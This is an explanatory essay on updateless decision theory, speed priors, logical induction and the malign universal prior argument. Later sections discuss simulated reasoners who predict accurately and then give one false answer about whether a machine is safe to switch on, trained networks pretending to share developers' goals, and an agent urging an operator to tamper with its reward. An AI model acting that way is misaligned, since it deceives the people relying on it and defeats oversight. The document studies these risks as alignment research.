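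Yudkowsky's main worry is that no human lifetime contains enough evidence to overcome such a prior's odds of 3^^^3 to one. Even if the mugger tore open the sky, the agent would still be certain that he was lying. For the same reason, the agent would have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if the theory implied that our descendants could create a large enough number of people. However, the agent's actions would still respond to evidence. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, and the agent pays while still believing that it is almost certainly being cheated.

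Yudkowsky finds this response suspicious and would rather conclude from the torn sky that the original probability was wrong. An updateless agent cannot do that because it has committed to its original weights.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests there may be a principled reason to do so, but also says the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. The proposal works badly for updateless agents because, as in the ten-phase calculation, every history falls below the cut-off after enough random bits, and the policy has no useful instructions left.

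### Should computability decide how much the future counts?

In 2007, Yudkowsky considered penalising computing time and called it "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He asked whether, if worlds that take a lot of computation are unlikely, we should think that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. An agent that adopted S_Kt only because it could compute it has no good answer, because its need for a computable prior is not evidence that the universe will end soon.

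Baez and Stay's result shows that this need does not determine the power b either. With b = 1/10, a benefit at 1,000 times the present age keeps half its value, compared with a thousandth under S_Kt. Suppose the agent can have 20 units now or 1,000 units at 100 times the present age. It takes the 20 if b = 1, because the later benefit is then worth 10 units, but it waits if b = 1/10, because the later benefit is then worth 631.

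Experience could also provide evidence against the steeper discount. If the universe doubled in age twenty times, an updating agent with S_Kt would still give the next doubling a chance of only one half. But an agent that had started with equal weight on b = 1 and b = 1/10 would by then favour the milder discount, b = 1/10, by about 260,000 to 1.

The discount can reasonably be defended, because any agent that has to finish its calculation must treat some distant possibilities as negligible. If the agent cancelled the 1/t discount by multiplying the utility of each benefit by the age at which it arrives, a steady benefit would be worth the same in every period forever, and no finite part of the calculation would be enough to determine which policy was best. A milder discount also makes convergence harder. With b = 1/10, convergence is assured only if utility grows more slowly than about the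 tenth root of running time.

If the weights express how much the agent cares about each world, as Dai proposed, the agent may simply prefer a discount that lets it reach a decision. Schmidhuber would reject treating the discount as a preference, because he derives it from a belief that whatever computes our world has limited resources.

These arguments support some discount, but not 1/t in particular. An agent with bounded utility can choose a milder one if it has enough computing power for the extra steps. It has to run programs for 2^10 steps with b = 1, or 2^100 steps with b = 1/10, to reduce the combined weight of the histories it leaves out as too slow to about one thousandth.

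## How much reasoning to do before committing

An agent that calculates a speed prior runs many programs before it chooses its policy. Running them for longer makes the weights more accurate, but the agent also learns more mathematics along the way. An updateless agent can lose by knowing too much mathematics when it commits. If it knows too little, it commits to a policy based on poor beliefs.

### A bet on a digit of pi

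Suppose Omega replaces the coin in Nesov's problem with a distant binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100, as it did for tails. If the digit is 1, it may pay out $10,000, as it did for heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth as much as it was with the coin. An agent that has calculated the digit and found a 0 knows that paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses unless it committed to paying before the calculation.

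A coin could land either way, and each result belongs to a possible world with its own program. But every program that calculates the digit correctly gets the same answer. If the digit is 0, there is no world in which it is 1, so an exact calculation of M, S or S_Kt gives no weight to the case where Omega pays out. The agent has only logical uncertainty, which comes from not having finished the calculation.

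An agent that cuts the calculation short doesn't learn the digit, but it still needs a way to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. In the first ten phases of FAST, no program runs for more than 512 steps. If the digit takes a million steps to calculate, the programs for worlds with this bet don't reach the bet's result in those phases, so they add nothing to the value of paying or of refusing.

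### Prices for mathematical statements

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to all mathematical statements in some formal language and improves them the longer it runs. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), the statements can concern famous conjectures, the outputs of long computations, or the inductor's own probabilities.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction with a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

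Suppose that shares in "this binary digit of π is 1" sold for 70 cents whenever the digit was too hard to calculate. About half of the digits are 1s, so a trader who sold one share for each digit would gain 20 cents a share on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore end up with prices near 50 cents for such digits. Once the traders can calculate a digit, its price moves towards $1 or zero.

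The condition limits only a trader's total profit in the long run, so the early prices can be almost anything. A market could badly misprice its first million statements and still meet the condition, because the traders' gains from those statements would be finite.

### Choosing a policy from a short run

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way for an agent to commit early and still use what it learns later. It has three steps:

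1. Run a logical inductor to an early stage f(n), where n is the last stage the agent has time to reach. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. Use the inductor's probabilities to estimate the expected utility of each candidate policy, and choose the best. A policy here is a program that takes the probabilities from a longer run and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor to stage n, give its probabilities to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

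With the base-2 logarithm, an agent that can reach stage 1,048,576 chooses its policy at stage 20. By then the inductor may not yet have prices for statements about numbers as large as 1,048,576, so the agent looks for the policy that would do best at some unknown later stage whose logarithm is 20.

In the bet on π, suppose the inductor can calculate the digit by stage n but not by the earlier stage f(n). At stage f(n), both values are priced at 50 cents, so the agent chooses a policy that pays. By stage n, the inductor has calculated that the digit is 0, and the policy still pays. But if someone offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, with no predictor involved, the policy could use the later price to back the winning side. In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point that an updateless agent never needs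 to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything as long as it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted.

Demski's agent also chooses a policy at random now and then, so that it can discover mistakes in its beliefs about policies it would otherwise never try. The proposal handles several standard problems:

| Problem | What the agent does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between $5 and $10 | Takes the $10 | Random choices that correct any false belief that taking the $10 is harmful |
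| The bet on π | Pays | A digit too hard to calculate by stage f(n) |
| A creator runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, at some cost to itself | Plants them | That the agent doesn't yet know, at stage f(n), that it exists |
| A blackmailer sends a demand if either a disaster is coming or the agent would pay, but not both | Refuses | Nothing special, since paying doesn't change the chance of disaster |

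It also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor fills a box if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only that box. The agent can run its inductor for long enough to work out the predictor's guess, and would then have reason to take both boxes. But if f(n) is small enough, the predictor can reproduce the short run in which the agent chose its policy. A policy of taking only that box therefore gets it filled, and a policy of doing so slightly more than 95 per cent of the time does better still.

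The result is less clear when two such agents play each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Demski thinks each might settle near cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other to. This is not quite stable, because either player could gain by cooperating a little less.

### The troll under the bridge

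The proposal seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing deliberately. If it crosses because of one of its random choices, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing is worth 0. It would then stay, except when it crossed at random, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Crossing would therefore be worth 0. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if crossing is provably worth 0, then it is worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing is worth 0, and from then on it stays and gets 5. A smaller f(n) only delays this, because f(n) eventually reaches the stage at which the inductor finds the proof.

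Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if prices jump to $1 once the inductor has a proof, but agreed that this needed more checking.

Demski also had wider reservations, and called the method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight. The results describe only what happens as n grows, and the method doesn't determine f. The agent also can't keep thinking about which policy to use, because it has already committed to one.

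### Stopping too early or too late

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski's 2019 follow-up, describes thinking for longer as a kind of updating. It also discusses an agent that decides how long to think. This works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how poor they are, but logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs that early.

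As an illustration, suppose that an inductor's beliefs become sensible at stage 2^20. Omega offers bets on three digits of π, which the inductor can calculate from stages 2^15, 2^30 and 2^60. If the digits are all 0, the agent's choices depend on when it commits:

| Stage at which the agent commits | Digit known from stage 2^15 | Digit known from stage 2^30 | Digit known from stage 2^60 |
|---|---|---|---|
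| 2^10 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| 2^25 | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| 2^40 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

There is no good time to commit for the easiest digit, because the inductor knows it before its other beliefs make sense.

An agent that commits to a policy while its beliefs are poor can lose a lot of money. Suppose the agent commits so early that it gives a 2 per cent chance to the false statement that 7,919 is the product of two smaller numbers. Omega asks for $100 a week because 7,919 is prime, and would have paid $10,000 a week if it weren't. Paying is worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102 a week by the agent's early beliefs. After 20 years, the agent has paid $104,000 to benefit a world that cannot exist. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects to committing from early mathematical beliefs for this reason.

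A world in which a distant digit of π is different cannot exist either. Demski accepts that an agent wanting to pay on easier digits must also take crazier possibilities seriously, and regards this as a trade-off.

If the agent faces the same bet repeatedly, with more computing time at each bet, the faster f grows, the sooner it stops paying. Suppose the inductor needs to reach stage 2^30 to calculate the digit. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent stops paying once it can reach stage 2^60. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it pays until it can reach stage 2^(2^30), which is far beyond any physical computer. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests that the agent could instead stop on the day it would have learned the digit if Omega had never appeared.

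Richard Ngo asked whether an even shorter run could decide how to use the short one. If each stage number is the base-2 logarithm of the next, an agent able to reach stage 2^64 would choose its policy at stage 64, following instructions it chose at stage 6. Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but also let the earliest layer make more silly decisions. Soto thinks an agent can know exactly which facts to learn only if it has already thought about them all or was lucky with its prior. Demski preferred to look for a rule that respects human intuitions about which facts a commitment should ignore.

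Competition makes early commitment more tempting. In Chicken, for example, two updateless players would each want to commit to daring before the other, and they could commit sooner by thinking less. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

### Comparison with a speed prior

Demski's method stops the inductor at stage f(n). The agent may use whatever the inductor has settled by then, and has to assign probabilities to everything else. A speed prior instead gives worlds gradually less weight the slower they are to compute, but this doesn't make the agent uncertain about what happens in them. An agent that could calculate S_Kt exactly would know every digit of π, and would refuse to pay whenever the digit was 0, however hard that digit was to calculate.

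A real agent has to stop calculating at some point, but the earlier reasons for choosing that point didn't involve bets on mathematics. Suppose utility is bounded and a digit of π takes 2^60 steps to calculate. An agent with the milder time penalty, b = 1/10, runs programs for about 2^100 steps, so it finds the digit before it commits and refuses to pay if the digit is 0. It therefore loses some of the gains from committing early. An agent with b = 1 can stop after about 2^10 steps, before it knows the digit, but it still needs something like a logical inductor to supply the odds.

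### Charging for time in mathematics

Another possibility is to apply a speed prior to mathematical statements directly, by charging each method of answering questions for its length and its running time. Participants in an online discussion of this idea compared general methods with a lookup table, which simply stores the answers. The following invented figures are for three programs that answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

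| Method | Length | Running time | Length only | Length + log2 of time | Length + time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search for proofs | 200 bits | 2^2000 steps | 200 | 2,200 | More than 2^2000 |
| Fast general method | 400 bits | 2^20 steps | 400 | 420 | About 1 million |
| Lookup table | 1,000 bits | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

Penalising only program length favours the slow search, which no one could ever finish. Adding the full running time to the penalty favours the lookup table, while adding only the logarithm of the time, as Levin does, favours the fast general method.

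The lookup table has no answer for question 1,001. A table that continues with "yes" is exactly as long as one that continues with "no", so a prior dominated by such tables gives both answers equal odds, even if the first 1,000 answers follow a simple pattern. An updateless agent with this prior would treat every question missing from its tables as a coin toss. If one of those questions were whether 7,919 is prime, the agent would be even more willing to pay $100 a week.

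Levin's cost doesn't always prevent this. Without the fast general method, the lookup table would win with a cost of 1,010, against 2,200 for the slow search. As one participant pointed out, a table eventually beats a brute-force search as the number of questions grows, unless the penalty rises extremely fast with length or extremely slowly with time. Someone in the discussion also suggested setting the penalty by weighing the benefit of accurate predictions against the computation they require, but couldn't see how to do this, because a worst-case analysis gets stuck on very rare cases and it was unclear how to average over the rest.

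### Which facts to learn first

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, by Diffractor, considers which facts an agent should learn before it commits. Omega pays the agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches Omega's bit 75 per cent of the time. Always agreeing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Agreeing only when the second bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

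The agent should therefore look, as long as Omega holds the other bit fixed when imagining what the agent would have done. Diffractor concludes that facts the predictor holds fixed are safe to learn, so an agent should learn all of them before choosing its policy. The agent can follow this rule only if it knows how the predictor reasons.

When Omega imagines a different mathematical fact, it is hard to say what it holds fixed. Suppose a digit of π is 1, and Omega imagines asking for the dollar in a world where the digit is 0. There are many ways to calculate the digit, and Omega may not have changed the result of the one the agent uses. If that result is unchanged, the imagined agent still gets a 1, realises that the situation isn't real, and pays, so the real agent receives its $2. If Omega has changed the result, the imagined agent gets a 0 and refuses, so the real agent receives nothing.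 The reward depends on how the agent calculates the digit, even when its real behaviour is the same, and Diffractor considers such a problem unfair.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to act as if it had learned a mathematical fact whenever that is to its advantage, as it would with the practice tosses in their coin example. They have not yet found a way to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation. In their approach, a policy responds to the inductor's entire list of probabilities. With only 100 statements and probabilities rounded to the nearest hundredth, there are more than 10^200 possible lists. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier piece by Demski, suggests that policies based on a few key beliefs might be enough. Using three beliefs would reduce the number of lists to about a million, but it is unclear how to choose them.

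Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor whose changes of belief can count as ordinary observations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this will support a satisfactory updateless theory, but they don't say when the agent should commit.

A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes a simpler rule, which is to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule would pay after a coin toss but refuse once it had calculated that the digit of π was 0. It would never have a reason to think less, so it wouldn't need a stopping time. It would lose money on bets like the one on π, but the commenter expected these to be rare.

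Soto doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. If Schmidhuber is right that apparent randomness comes from a fast pseudorandom generator, an agent that discovered the generator could calculate a coin toss in advance, just like a digit of π. Soto also worries that other agents might gain an advantage by committing before doing the mathematics. In a 2019 essay, Demski leans towards a similar division between the two kinds of uncertainty, but is uncomfortable treating them so differently.

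None of the proposals that let an agent commit before doing the mathematics includes a principled stopping time. Demski wrote at the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that it would be surprising if a principled stopping time existed, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say about the question. Demski's more recent essay *Coherent Care* still lists which mathematical truths should be built into the prior as one of the main philosophical questions for updateless decision theory.

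## Whether reasoners inside simulated worlds could steer the policy

The earlier trades included predictors in other worlds by assumption. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the universal prior M would give intelligent beings in other worlds a reason to become such predictors. Short programs can generate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, and some inhabitants may shape what their world's program prints to influence whoever relies on M. A prior that penalises computing time makes such influence harder, but it also penalises the true explanation of our observations if our world is slow to compute.

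### Short programs with inhabitants

Suppose someone uses M to predict what a person will type next. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) compares several programs that could do this. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates our whole universe and picks out the typing. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on the result. M ignores running time, so this extra step doesn't reduce the fourth program's weight if the other universe is simple enough to describe.

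Christiano's argument, which Xu expands, has four steps:

1. A very short program can produce a world with intelligent life. Xu's rough estimate is 16 bytes for a world based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. About 6 bytes specify the rules, 8 the starting pattern, and 2 the cell whose states the program prints.
2. The inhabitants discover that their world has simple laws, and realise that M therefore gives weight to whatever their world prints.
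3. They work out what data someone elsewhere is using M to predict, and make their world print accurate predictions. Their program keeps its weight as the data arrive.
4. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they print a false one that serves their own aims.

The inhabitants' main advantage is that they can choose their targets. A program that simulates our universe needs many bits to specify which camera or keyboard to read. The inhabitants can work this out by looking for places where someone relies on M. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by ignoring people whose reference machine makes their world complicated to describe, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these factors amount to 30 to 40 bits.

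*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of M that might attract reasoners inside simulated worlds. People use M to predict the bits that a human will produce after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and the prediction influences what they do.

### Doubts about the argument

Michael Cohen, who has designed an agent with a speed prior, objects that the inhabitants can't see what their program prints, because the reference machine writes its output on a tape that nothing in the simulated world can read. They therefore don't know which events the program prints, or whether a given event produces a 0 or a 1. Cohen thinks that if their program has matched the data so far, they would do best to carry on as normal.

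Christiano replies that the inhabitants could send the same message through many possible channels at once. A program that reads a particular camera on Earth also needs a complicated rule to find it. He supposes that a random output rule has a chance of 2^(−1000) of reading that camera and 2^(−600) of reading the highest-energy events in the universe. If the inhabitants could control those events, a random rule would be 2^400 times as likely to read their message as to read the camera. Both numbers are invented, so the example shows only that not knowing the output rule need not stop the inhabitants from steering the policy.

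*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that M is uncomputable, so the inhabitants can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They would have to use some approximation to guess what a user of M would do. A speed prior removes this obstacle, because if an agent can calculate its own policy, the inhabitants of a world with more computing power can repeat the calculation.

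Cole Wyeth was sceptical for another reason. He argued that if M reasons correctly and concludes that it may be in a simulation, then perhaps we should believe that too, and there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he reports having partly abandoned this view.

### What a time charge changes

Xu suggests that a speed prior might reduce the inhabitants' influence because their program has to compute so much before it prints anything useful. Life has to evolve, discover the laws of its world, and simulate other worlds, and a program that predicts the data directly skips these steps.

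Wei Dai suggests, however, that the program could contain an artificial reasoner from the start instead of evolving one, which would save most of the time. Such a reasoner could also design better predictors than a blind search over short programs would find. Christiano gives the example of scientists who discover the laws of physics and then use them to design fast approximations. The laws may be short, but the approximations may take far more bits to write down. A program that predicts directly must include all those bits, while a reasoner can work them out from the laws.

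As an illustration, suppose three programs have predicted our observations equally well so far. The physics program simulates our universe exactly, including its quantum effects, on a classical machine. The direct predictor consists of fast approximations. The inhabited program contains reasoners who discover similar approximations. The last three columns give each program's cost in bits, so a cost of 900 means a weight of 2^(−900):

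| Program | Length | Running time | Cost under M | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics program | 970 bits | 2^300 steps | 970 | 1,270 | 2,240 |
| Direct predictor | 1,000 bits | 2^40 steps | 1,000 | 1,040 | 2,040 |
| Inhabited program | 900 bits | 2^180 steps | 900 | 1,080 | 1,980 |

The inhabited program is 100 bits shorter than the direct predictor and 2^140 times slower. M gives more weight to the inhabited program. Under S_Kt, the penalty for running time outweighs the 100 bits and puts the direct predictor ahead by 2^40 to 1. S counts the 100 bits twice, which puts the inhabited program back in front by 2^60 to 1. The second penalty for length made an agent harder to fool with faked quantum computers, but here it makes the agent easier to manipulate.

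A milder time penalty also helps the inhabitants. With b = 1/10, which seemed attractive for long futures, the penalty for the delay is only 14 bits, and the inhabited program gets the most weight by a wide margin. Both speed priors rank the physics program last because a classical machine simulates quantum effects so slowly. A quantum reference machine would reduce that program's penalty.

A reviewer of Xu's essay doubts that any speed prior is a robust defence. The reviewer thinks the attack needs only an agent that prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as predictions of its own observations, and can reason about which worlds would simulate it. An agent with a speed prior can meet all three conditions.

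### Cohen's agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a much harsher time penalty. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. The agent tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps, so it should have no reason to seek power outside the room.

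The difficulty is that the agent has to learn how its rewards arise. One model of the world might predict the reward the operator types in, while another predicts the number the computer's memory will hold a year later. Their predictions match as long as nobody tampers with the memory, but an agent that used the second model would want to persuade the operator to arrange tampering after leaving.

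The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every computing step the model may use per episode. With β = 1/2, needing 100 extra steps per episode lowers a model's weight by 100 bits. Under S_Kt, a 100-bit penalty corresponds to a running time 2^100 times as long.

To make the memory model slower, Cohen and colleagues sometimes have the operator take a drug that causes amnesia before leaving the room. A model that looks a year ahead has to predict whether this will happen, and wastes computation when the prediction is wrong. They prove that the agent will eventually plan only with models in which influencing the outside world can't raise its reward, provided that β is small enough and each model has a large enough fixed allowance of extra steps. The proof relies on several assumptions, including that wrong predictions always waste some time, and doesn't establish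 when the agent becomes safe.

The penalty applies to the steps allowed in each episode, so it doesn't grow with the number of episodes. This matters because the agent plans with the single most probable model, and the proof requires the true model to have positive weight. S and S_Kt give every infinite history zero weight. They can still predict well as mixtures of many programs, but Cohen says the approach seems to fail if the agent selects only one program.

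### The debate about the penalty

Dai and Christiano questioned this penalty in an online discussion with Cohen. Dai first asked whether the reference machine needed to be quantum, because on a classical machine an accurate model of our world might take so many steps that the agent would never receive enough data to overcome the penalty. Cohen agreed that this was a practical problem, though not a flaw in the theorem.

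Dai then worried that the leading model might instead contain an alien superintelligence that ran quickly on a classical machine and predicted the operator accurately until it had a chance to manipulate someone. Cohen replied that the aliens must use some method of prediction, and a program that used the same method without the aliens would be faster. Dai answered that that program might also be longer, because the aliens could invent a method that would take many bits to write down.

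Dai argued that choosing β could not easily solve this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. In the example, the running times in the table are steps per episode, and the physics program gains 1,000 bits per episode over cruder models by predicting better. It can overtake them within 1,000 episodes only if its time penalty is at most about a million (2^20) bits. Since it uses 2^300 steps, the penalty per step must be at most 2^(−280) bits. The inhabited program uses 2^180 steps, so its penalty would be at most 2^(−100) bits, and its shorter length would put it ahead of the physics program.

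With β = 1/2, the penalty is one bit per step. The inhabited program is then no threat for any realistic period, but even the direct predictor needs about a billion episodes to overtake the crudest models, or about 125,000 years at one episode an hour. Dai asked whether any value of β would make the agent both safe and intelligent enough to be useful.

Cohen proposed starting with a safe β, then excluding models that used fewer than a minimum number of steps and raising that minimum until the agent performed as well as a human. If a safe β was too harsh, he expected the agent to be useless but not dangerous. He also thought the inhabitants would find it hard to win. They would lose to faster models if their methods were slower than the agent's prior favoured, and to more accurate models if their methods were too crude. Their best course would be to match the agent's own speed prior, but a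 program could apply that prior directly, without any inhabitants.

Christiano thought this missed the benefit of reasoning, because scientists learn the laws of physics and work out which approximations will be good instead of trying short methods one after another. Cohen replied that a speed prior also includes programs that do science honestly, and that these should be shorter than programs that do science and then betray the user. One answer to this kind of reply, in Xu's essay, is that the betrayal needs no extra instructions if it follows from goals that the inhabitants already have.

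They also disagreed about whether inhabitants could invent a method and run it at full speed. Christiano compared this to exploiting a bug that lets an attacker run any program on a computer. But Cohen's prior counts steps on a separate machine for each model, so an inhabitant who invents a new method has to simulate it on a machine built for something else, which takes longer. Dai accepted this for some machines but thought the program could have the most important parts of the method built in.

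The discussion didn't settle the question. Christiano saw good arguments for the penalty only when running time mattered so much that program length hardly counted, and said the necessary penalty depended on the physics of the world. Dai concluded that informal reasoning wasn't enough and they needed the mathematics.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) replaced the penalty on time with one on memory. A model has limited memory during an episode, and its weight falls by a fixed factor for each extra cell. Between episodes it has unlimited memory and can compute what has happened outside the room. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should therefore need more memory than one that doesn't. Cohen et al. prove that the probability of the agent eventually becoming safe approaches 1 as the penalty increases.

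Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for their assumption about memory by comparing neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. Larger environments generally went with wider networks, which ranged from 8 to 1,600 units. The evidence is weak because the tasks differed in more than size. Penalizing memory has another advantage. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one with modest memory if it has exponentially more time, so a memory penalty need not make quantum worlds as improbable as a time penalty would.

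### Speed penalties for trained models

Some researchers have proposed penalising computing time when training neural networks, to discourage deception. A network that pretends to share its developers' goals has to plan the pretence as well as do the task. If training favoured the fastest network that did the task well, it might leave no time for that planning.

According to Xu, Evan Hubinger objects that a fast program can create slow ones. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Ensuring that the network is also fast would lengthen the search, so the fastest program overall may use a slow network that has time to plan a deception.

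Proposals since 2022 include limiting the average computation per task, because a limit set by the hardest task leaves spare computation on easy ones. Other proposals are to enlarge a network gradually until it performs well enough, or to reward it for answering early. Critics point out that several of these methods would make training very expensive, and that a network with memory could spread its planning over many tasks. Speed penalties may also favour shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations. The arguments on both sides remain mostly informal.

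### Predictors that update

For an agent that only predicts and updates, the usual limits on errors also apply to errors caused by manipulation. In the illustration, the direct predictor has a weight of 2^(−1040) under S_Kt, so the agent makes at most 1,040 errors from ignorance and manipulation combined. Under S the limit is about 2,040.

A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* makes a similar point about a prior that includes only programs below a fixed length and running time. The prior's total prediction loss, in bits, exceeds that of any fast predictor in that class by at most the length of the predictor's program.

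But the inhabitants can choose when to make their errors. They might predict perfectly for years and then give one false answer about whether a new machine is safe to switch on. Their program would lose weight, but the damage might be permanent. Cohen acknowledged that his theorem allows any finite number of such incidents and assumes the agent survives them. Dai remarked that even one incident could be a disaster.

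### Policies fixed in advance

An updateless agent never removes the inhabited program's weight. So even if the agent knows that it lives in the world of the physics program, the inhabitants of the other world can offer it a trade like those between F and G, without needing to deceive it. They reward the agent in their world if it would do what they want in its own.

The relevant comparison is now between the inhabited program and the physics program. M favours the inhabited program by 2^70 to 1, S_Kt by 2^190 to 1, and S by 2^260 to 1. Under S_Kt, the agent would give up almost 2^190 units of utility in its own world for one unit in the inhabited program's world. The time penalty protected the forecaster by favouring the direct predictor. But the direct predictor computes only the agent's observations, so it gives no weight to other people or distant events that the agent may care about.

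Updateless choice offers one kind of protection against the inhabitants, but in this example it is enough only under M. In Dai's version, the prior gives weight to whole worlds that contain the agent's decision procedure, so a world's program needn't specify which camera the agent sees through. If 100 of the physics program's 970 bits serve only that purpose, removing them puts the physics program ahead of the inhabited program by 2^30 to 1 under M. The physics program is so slow that the inhabited program still leads under both speed priors, by 2^90 to 1 under S_Kt and by 2^60 to 1 under S.

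An agent with a fixed policy can also refuse to respond to threats, which gives the inhabitants no reason to make them. Xu notes that if nobody relied on M for important decisions, nobody would gain by trying to influence it. Refusing an offer of a real benefit is harder to justify, because the agent would be turning down a gain by its own weights.

Xu also suggests letting precise historical data determine the reference machine, so that the inhabitants can't easily predict which version of the prior the agent will use. This might protect a forecaster, but for an updateless agent it raises the same problem as choosing a quantum reference machine because of physics experiments.

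In a related online discussion, one commenter thought that an updateless agent could mostly ignore simulations, because its choices affect much more outside them. This works only if the agent already knows what it values. If it has to learn its values by observing people, the inhabitants could show it simulated people with different values. Its policy for interpreting such observations would then depend on the simulations' weight and how much was at stake in them.

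Christiano objected to relying on the speed prior because it doesn't reflect how much we would care about the consequences of our decisions in different worlds. An agent could therefore use S_Kt to make forecasts and different weights to choose its policy.
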